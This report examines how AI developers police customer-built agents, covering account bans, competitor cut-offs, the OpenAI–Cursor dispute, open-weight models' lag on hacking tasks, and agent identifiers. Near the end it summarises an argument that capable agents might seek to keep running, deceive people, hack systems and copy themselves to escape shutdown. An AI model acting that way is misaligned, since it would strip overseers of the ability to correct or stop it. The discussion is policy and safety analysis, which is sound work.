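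OpenAI explained in its European report for 2024 how it decides whether to close an account. An automated system keeps a history of each account's violations and warns the user that the account may be at risk. Trained staff usually review the individual violations that could lead to closure. OpenAI closes accounts for egregious violations, such as uploading child abuse material, and for repeated lesser ones. Staff also review appeals.

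OpenAI can restrict a GPT without closing its creator's account. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user customises with instructions, documents and sometimes a connection to an outside service, so some GPTs come close to being agents. OpenAI can remove a GPT from its store or stop anyone except its creator from using it. It also checks GPTs automatically when creators first make them shareable and again when creators submit them to the store. These checks are an automated version of the review that OpenAI once required for API applications.

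OpenAI can take down a GPT because GPTs run inside ChatGPT, but it can't take down a program on a customer's own server. If an API customer has one harmful agent and nine harmless ones, OpenAI can refuse only the harmful agent's requests if it can tell them from the others, but closing the account stops all ten agents.

OpenAI also describes individual cases publicly. In a February 2026 report, covered in Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), it said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister. Some of the users posed as a dating agency, law firms or US officials. OpenAI would have had the same reasons to ban them whether they typed every message themselves or had an agent do it.

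### The campaign bot, the gun mount and the toy bear

Three customers who built products on OpenAI's models lost access after their products attracted public attention. The details come from press coverage at the time and short statements by OpenAI, so they are less certain than the ban totals.

In January 2024, supporters of Dean Phillips, who was running against Joe Biden in the Democratic primary, launched a chatbot that imitated him. The start-up Delphi had built it. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account just after The Washington Post wrote about the bot, and the bot went offline. OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The bot told voters that it was an AI, but the rules made no exception for that.

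In January 2025 an engineer posted videos of a rifle on a motorised mount that he controlled by speaking to an OpenAI model. The model turned his instructions into commands, which his program used to move the gun. OpenAI cut him off under its rules on weapons and on automating systems that can affect people's safety. It said it had identified the violation and told him to stop before journalists asked about it. The videos had spread widely by then, so OpenAI may have learned about the gun from them.

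In November 2025 a US consumer group, the PIRG Education Fund, published tests of an AI teddy bear made by FoloToy. The bear had discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find dangerous objects such as knives. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy withdrew the bear, carried out a safety review and soon put it back on sale.

Only the gun mount was much like an agent, since the other two products just talked. OpenAI objected to the engineer connecting its model to a weapon. It would probably have had no reason to stop him from using almost the same program to point a camera.

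Monitoring might have caught some of these products earlier. Delphi's program probably told the model in each request to speak as Dean Phillips, and a classifier could look for politicians' names in such instructions. The bear's conversations about knives would have been harder to judge, because OpenAI would also have needed to know that the bear was a children's toy. The gun would have been the hardest to detect if the requests only said things like "turn 30 degrees left", though anyone who saw the video could tell that it was a gun.

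### Cutting off competitors

Anthropic has restricted access at least three times for competitors or for companies it expected to become part of one. Accounts of these cases also come mostly from the press.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude with their own API keys. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Windsurf objected that it had been willing to pay for the capacity. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Windsurf regained access after Cognition bought it.

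In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, breaching terms that barred customers from using Claude to build competing services. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

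Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in January 2026. They had been using it through Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. According to an internal message that became public, Cursor had told xAI that Anthropic was applying a new policy to its major competitors. xAI expected its staff to be less productive for a while but planned to build its own tools, according to the message. If this account is right, Anthropic was able to cut off Cursor's customers at xAI because Cursor knew who they were and cooperated.

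None of these disputes was about a dangerous agent. Anthropic sold Claude to many other companies for the same kind of coding work.

### OpenAI and Cursor

The best-documented dispute then arose over Cursor. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones in the meantime.

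OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, which also owned Twitter and xAI. It didn't accuse Cursor itself of anything, and praised Cursor's team. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Benzinga reports that the violation was distillation, which xAI had used to train its chatbot Grok. OpenAI also said it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra, its upcoming model.

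OpenAI had reason to decide quickly because its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership. If it had waited for evidence that SpaceX was misusing its models, it might have lost this right. OpenAI then gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed.

The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex.

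Both explanations could be true. OpenAI had good grounds to worry about distillation, given what Musk had said in court. A coding tool also handles a huge number of model replies, including many from long agentic jobs, which a competitor would want for training. But OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to leave Cursor even if SpaceX had a spotless record.

The cut-off would not have stopped developers from running agents in Cursor on OpenAI's models, because they could have entered their own API keys and paid OpenAI's standard prices. OpenAI would then have had thousands of separate customers instead of one large one. That might have weakened OpenAI's protection against distillation, if SpaceX could still see the replies that passed through its program.

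In the end, OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026). SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of that month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool and expanded access to Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams.

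According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Grok Build said it was committed to offering a variety of models from other companies. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI hasn't described the protections in any detail.

It is therefore hard to know why OpenAI changed its mind. SpaceX may have accepted technical limits that made distillation much harder. Clubic also relays two unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI.

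If the new protections are substantial, OpenAI got them by threatening to cut SpaceX off. The threat had force because SpaceX had just spent $60 billion on a product whose users wanted OpenAI's models. OpenAI also knew whom to negotiate with. It has no such leverage over a fraudster with a stolen card, who loses little by abandoning an account.

### Harm, publicity or competition?

OpenAI acted after publicity in all three product cases and in the Project December case. These cases are a biased sample, because newspapers rarely write about a small company whose account OpenAI closed after its own systems detected a violation, so they don't show that OpenAI acts mainly to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic's millions of bans must include many customers who never appeared in the press.

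The cases show that publicity can reveal problems that the developer missed in its own monitoring or had not acted on. FoloToy was already selling its bear when the consumer group tested it. The group could buy the product and talk to it as a child might, whereas OpenAI saw a stream of requests from one company's account.

Harm and competition are also hard to separate. FoloToy's bear could have hurt a child, and the gun's danger was obvious. The harm from the Phillips bot was much less clear, but OpenAI enforced a rule against it. In the four commercial cases, Anthropic and OpenAI objected to helping a competitor, or to the risk that it would copy their models. Neither claimed that the customer's product had injured anyone.

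The nearest thing to a rule against agents was Anthropic's restriction on outside harnesses, and that applied only to subscriptions.

A developer that wanted no agents on its model could use the same powers more broadly. It could start by ending its contracts with companies whose agent products advertise that they run on its model. These companies have names, offices and customers, so they couldn't easily return under a false identity. This might remove much of the commercial agent market built on the model, but not the agents people build for themselves. As in the Windsurf and Cursor cases, users of a banned product might also enter their own API keys, unless the developer learned to recognise the product's requests.

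Large customers would also be the most expensive to lose. If a developer earned a tenth of its revenue from one coding company, it would have a strong reason to overlook a borderline violation. The bakery's owner couldn't expect the same patience. OpenAI gave SpaceX 76 days' notice and then an extension, while Anthropic closed an average of about 4.8 million accounts every 76 days in the first half of 2026.

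### Can outsiders check?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the December edition of a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. It used 100 yes-or-no style questions, called indicators. Two of them cover enforcement of usage policies, one on the process a company follows and the other on how often it takes action.

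Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the previous year. Part of that fall may be because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. xAI and the image generator company Midjourney tied for last place with scores of 14.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%. Anthropic did not agree, so the researchers compiled its report from public information.

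The five companies that released open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight that kept their models closed, in every part of the Index. This makes enforcement harder to judge, because the closed developers are the ones that can cut customers off.

The Index measures disclosure, so a good score wouldn't show that a company enforces its rules well. It also wouldn't reveal much about agents, because the only indicator with "agent" in its name covers which technical protocols a model supports for agents. A company could publish its enforcement process and total number of bans without disclosing whether it had ever closed an account because of what an agent did.

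Outsiders can check some cases. Journalists could see that the Phillips bot had gone offline, and Cursor's users could see which models it offered. But outsiders can't check a ban on an unnamed account, or test OpenAI's claim that it found the gun mount before anyone asked. The terms that settled a dispute can remain secret even when both sides are public companies or public figures, as with OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX.

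Developers could publish more without naming customers or helping attackers. They could separate API bans from consumer bans, list the rule behind each group of bans, and state how many involved automated tool use. They could also estimate how many banned accounts belonged to someone they had banned before. Anthropic would have a very different problem if 10 million of its 11.4 million bans involved people returning under new names than if each ban involved a different person.

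## Could refused customers go elsewhere, and could joint rules stop that?

A customer refused by one developer can usually have the same agent running on a rival's model within days. If every leading developer refused, the customer could use an open-weight model. Open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which hardly matters for most agents but still matters for the hardest hacking. Developers and governments have started to act together against some customers and some harms, but none of their joint measures forbids agents as such.

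### From Claude Code to Codex in a weekend

In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic began asking some users for ID, The Information reported that the co-founder of an AI start-up in Beijing had suddenly lost access to Claude Code. He didn't know whether the new checks were the reason. Over the weekend he started using OpenAI's Codex instead.

OpenAI also bans customers in China, but The Information notes that the company didn't require ID. (OpenAI did ask for ID from organisations that wanted certain models through its API, but the founder evidently got access to Codex without it.) Even if two developers have the same rule, a refused customer can go to whichever enforces it less strictly.

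This is only one man's story, but The Information also writes that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because start-ups and large technology companies got around its restrictions. A customer who lost access could also go to a reseller, as the labs behind the distillation campaigns did.

Moving an agent to another model usually takes little work. The bakery's owner would open an account with another developer, change the address and key in her program, and perhaps adjust the format of her tool descriptions. `get_quote` and `draft_order` would stay the same. A company that had spent months tuning its instructions to one model would have more work, because it would need to test everything again.

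If no closed developer would serve the owner, she could use an open-weight model without buying hardware. Companies such as Fireworks and Together run these models on their own servers and sell access through APIs. If they refused her too, she could rent a server and run the model herself, or use a smaller model on her own computer.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took that day's best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average. This comparison is lenient because a small difference in scores may not count as significant. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the older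 model, the lag rose to six months.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other, so Epoch's estimate of four months may understate how far behind the open-weight models are. Epoch gives two other reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

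In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an October estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
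| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. Epoch used a different set of tests, so its October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

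The long attacks are the best guide to what a hacking agent could do. One requires the agent to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long task. AISI also treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the separate tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks to test on.

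Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it still well behind the leading American models on offensive hacking. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it from developing ways to exploit software flaws.

The tests may not reflect how agents are used in practice. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, points out that Epoch's and CAISI's comparisons run coding tasks in a simple loop, whereas developers train their models in fuller scaffolds such as Claude Code. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

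Price would not stop refused customers from switching to another model. At advertised prices, one full run of AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What a refusal delays

Suppose closed models become able to do a certain job in January, and open-weight models follow in July. If every closed developer refused customers from the start, anyone who wanted an agent for that job would have to wait until July. If they began refusing in May, the delay would be only two months, and if they began in July or later, there would be no delay.

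Most commercial agents do jobs that open-weight models can already handle. The bakery's agent compares three prices, which models could do years ago. Programming is harder, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved more than 95% of the longer programming tasks described earlier, even with a minimal scaffold. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that these two models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A refused customer would still have an agent, though its work might be slightly worse.

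Refusal matters more for long jobs at the limit of what the best models can do. Suppose the length of the jobs agents can complete doubles every four months, and the best closed model can manage a ten-hour job. A model four months behind could manage five hours, and a model seven months behind about three. For an attacker who needs ten hours of unbroken work, that gap could decide whether the attack succeeds, although a skilled person could step in whenever the agent got stuck.

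AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses. For some attacks, that time has already run out. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the weakness. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed developer could therefore no longer prevent these attacks by refusing to help, since an attacker with $1,000 could use GLM-5.3 instead.

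An attacker who is refused Claude and moves to a downloaded model gets a weaker agent, but no developer can monitor the attacker or close their account, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 group. A developer that mainly wants to interrupt attacks may therefore prefer to keep serving some suspicious customers and watch them for a while, although it takes responsibility for what they do in the meantime.

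### Why no developer wants to ban agents alone

Suppose 40% of all agents run on one developer's model. If the developer bans agents and 95% of the affected customers move to rivals' models, the total number of agents falls by only 2%. The developer loses all its revenue from agents, and its rivals collect most of it.

That revenue is large. SemiAnalysis attributes Anthropic's growth largely to coding and agentic work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell their own agents, so banning customers' agents would look like an attempt to remove competitors unless the companies withdrew their own too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that competition between companies and between countries rewards those who build more autonomous systems. The 2026 dispute over subscriptions was a small example, since OpenAI welcomed the outside harnesses that Anthropic had turned away.

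By banning agents, a developer would give up a fast-growing market to its rivals. It would also gain nothing by replacing its API customers with agents, because they already pay for every token. A ban might cost less when the developer is short of computing power, since its revenue might hardly fall if customers without agents bought all the freed capacity.

### Could the leading developers act together?

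If the developers of the strongest models all refused agents, customers couldn't switch to an equally good model. CAISI's tests suggest that this would affect the most capable agents. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The best data on how many agents depend on a few suppliers come from Staufer and colleagues, who examined 30 products and found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. They warn that a price change or an outage at one supplier could cause problems for many agents at once. For the same reason, a joint ban by the three companies that make these models would have disrupted most of the 30 products.

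However, the list describes the market at the end of 2025, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 existed, and leaves out tools made only for coding. Five of the 30 agents came from companies incorporated in China, where developers run their own models. There doesn't seem to be a public count of all agents in use, broken down by model.

The effect of a joint ban would depend on how many customers settled for a weaker model. If the companies in the agreement supplied 90% of agents and 80% of the affected customers moved to open-weight models, the ban would remove 18% of agents. That is nine times as many as in the example of a single developer, but most agents would remain. The ban might also stop legitimate uses more than harmful ones, because a hospital with strict rules about its suppliers might give up on agents, while a thief would quickly switch to an open-weight model.

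An agreement would also be hard to keep. Each company could win its competitors' customers by leaving early or by enforcing the ban a little less strictly, as the Beijing founder's case illustrates. In the United States and the European Union, an agreement between competitors to refuse a whole class of customers can also be illegal under competition law. A government could remove that problem by imposing the rule itself, but its law wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

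Some customers would have good reasons to object. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A rule that removed both closed agents and capable open-weight models would have taken away that defence.

### What joint measures exist?

Developers and governments have tried or proposed several more limited forms of joint action. The table shows what each one targets and its status in late 2026.

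| Measure | Aimed at | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing signs of abuse | Harms, and the customers behind them | In use, voluntary |
| Common identity checks or ban lists | Customers | No common scheme known |
| Customer checks by US cloud companies | Customers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never made final |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Harms | In force since August 2026 |
| White House review of frontier models | Harms | In use, voluntary |
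| Agent identifiers | Agents | Mostly proposals, with a few products identifying themselves |

After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. If Anthropic closes an account used to attack a hospital, it could send OpenAI the internet addresses the attacker used, and OpenAI could look for them in its traffic. Such a warning might have helped in the Mexican case, where the operator turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped helping. But attackers can change their addresses, and a warning helps only if it arrives before the attack is over. The companies don't publish what they share or how quickly, so outsiders can't tell how many attackers the sharing has stopped.

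OpenAI and Anthropic each run their own identity checks, so a customer banned by one can try the other. If they used a shared list, a passport linked to a serious ban at Anthropic would also trigger an alert at OpenAI. This would make bans much more effective against people who use their own documents, but it would do little to stop people who get access through hired consultants or stolen keys.

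A shared list would also spread mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If other developers had copied those bans automatically, an innocent customer might have lost access to every leading model at once and had to appeal to each company separately. A fairer scheme would share only serious, reviewed cases and give the customer one place to appeal. It would also have to leave out commercial disputes, or a developer could use the list to cut a competitor off from the whole industry.

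**Checks by cloud companies.** In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. An ordinary model API probably wouldn't count, because the customer only sends text to a model that someone else runs. But the rule would have applied to a foreigner who rented a server to run an open-weight model. It could therefore have closed off one alternative for refused customers, though not for those with their own hardware or a cloud provider outside the United States.

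In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the proposal's AI reporting duties. The identity checks didn't depend on that order, because they were based on one he had signed in 2021. Even so, the proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, test a model, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

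The strictest duties fall on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In deciding whether a model belongs in this group, the Commission may consider how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use. That is about as close as these rules come to covering agents. They don't require developers to stop customers from building them, and the Commission would not be concerned with the bakery's agent.

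If evidence showed that customers' agents were causing large-scale harm, the Commission could perhaps require better monitoring or limits on a model's use. It can also apply these powers to open-weight models that pose systemic risk, but they would be much harder to use there, because withdrawing a model from the market wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

**The White House review.** According to The Next Web, the US government reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk under a voluntary framework, but the framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far. A customer who wanted to avoid the safeguards resulting from these reviews could therefore turn to an open-weight model.

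### Giving agents an identity

Agent identifiers are the only measure in the table designed specifically for agents. They wouldn't prevent anyone from building an agent, but they could help people find out which agent did something and stop that agent.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this could be useful. Chocron and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that an OpenAI model was responsible and ask OpenAI to step in.

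Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers in several papers. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an identifier is a label on some of an agent's outputs that lets certain people see that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It can come with an "agent card" with more information about the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares identifiers to the serial numbers on consumer products, which let a manufacturer recall a faulty batch. A user account is less precise because it distinguishes customers but not the agents each one runs.

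Suppose one of the bakery's agents starts sending a flour supplier hundreds of orders an hour. If each order carried the agent's identifier, and the bakery's program sent the same identifier to the developer, the supplier could report the faulty agent and the developer could refuse its requests without closing the bakery's whole account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares this to an operating system stopping one process without shutting down the computer. An identifier could also link an agent to the smaller agents it creates to do parts of a job. However, attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

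But the customer's program sends the orders, so it can leave out the identifier or copy someone else's. A digital signature makes copying harder. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied, only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from by checking the signature against a published key. OpenAI can do this because it runs that agent on its own computers. It couldn't make the bakery's program sign anything, although it could offer signing as a service.

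Websites could put pressure on agent builders by turning away agents without a valid identifier, but they would first have to recognise those agents. Six of the 30 products present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and only seven publish stable details that websites can use to verify them. The makers of Browser Use advertise that it gets past systems designed to block bots. Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. That threat may do more to change companies' behaviour than a voluntary standard would.

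An honest company would probably accept identifiers for its agents if suppliers and banks began to insist on them, but a thief wouldn't use one. The hidden marks that Chocron and colleagues tested don't rely on agents to disclose who runs them, though they don't work on a model that the thief runs on their own computer.

### The case for restricting agents at the source

All these measures still let people build agents. The strongest argument for preventing agents altogether is that a sufficiently capable one might be impossible to stop once it is running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes this argument about AI systems that exceed human abilities.

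Nobody yet knows how to specify an agent's goals so that it reliably avoids unwanted behaviour. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and gains resources, so it may come to seek both. If it could also deceive people and hack computers better than any human, it might hide its intentions and copy itself to many machines before anyone tried to switch it off. The paper accepts that the probability of this is unknown, but argues that because the harm could include human extinction, nobody should build such agents until there is good reason to believe they are safe.

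If the argument is right, monitoring could fail when it is most needed. Closing an account stops an agent that depends on a closed model, but it wouldn't stop one that had stolen the model's weights or found another model to run on. There is little evidence that today's agents could do this for long, so the argument is mainly about future systems. Its supporters would reply that clear evidence might come too late to act on.

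The paper instead proposes building a "Scientist AI", which would explain what it observes and estimate how likely different answers are, without pursuing goals. A medical researcher could ask it which experiment would best separate two theories, run the experiment, and return with the results. The hope is that this would give people many of the benefits of advanced AI without the greatest risks.

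Selling such a system through an API would bring back the problem of customer-built agents. A Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, a feature meant to help stop it from becoming an agent. But the paper acknowledges that someone could turn it into one by adding its outputs and new observations to the next question, as a scaffold does.

A Scientist AI might still be safer to build on than today's models. If its training worked as intended, it would have no goals of its own, so an agent built on it would pursue only what the customer wanted. That would reduce the danger of an AI acting against everyone's wishes, but not the danger from a customer who wanted to rob a hospital. The paper also warns that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some of the original risks. It suggests having a second copy check whether an answer might cause harm before anyone sees it.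 This check could catch a request for a dangerous virus, but it would have more trouble with the hospital request because the second copy couldn't see the security firm's contract either.

The proposal also needs other suppliers to cooperate. If one company sold only non-agentic systems while others sold agents, customers who wanted agents would go to the others. The paper acknowledges this and calls global coordination "the only solution" to such a race. The paper expresses hope that countries would agree more easily if a safer system offered most of the same benefits.

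The paper also predicts that some people will build dangerous agents anyway, out of carelessness, greed or malice, so it suggests using the Scientist AI to check an agent's actions and block harmful ones. That would help a company that wanted safe agents, but it wouldn't restrain anyone who chose not to install the check. The paper warns that well-behaved AI systems might not protect everyone else, because an attacker's system could release a virus quickly, while testing and producing a vaccine would take months even with AI's help.

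An incomplete ban would therefore leave much of the danger in place. It could still be worth having, because the developers of the strongest models could act together to delay the most capable agents, and the risk is likely to grow with an agent's capabilities, according to the paper. If the lags measured in 2026 hold, these developers might gain four to seven months to bring the remaining suppliers into an agreement.
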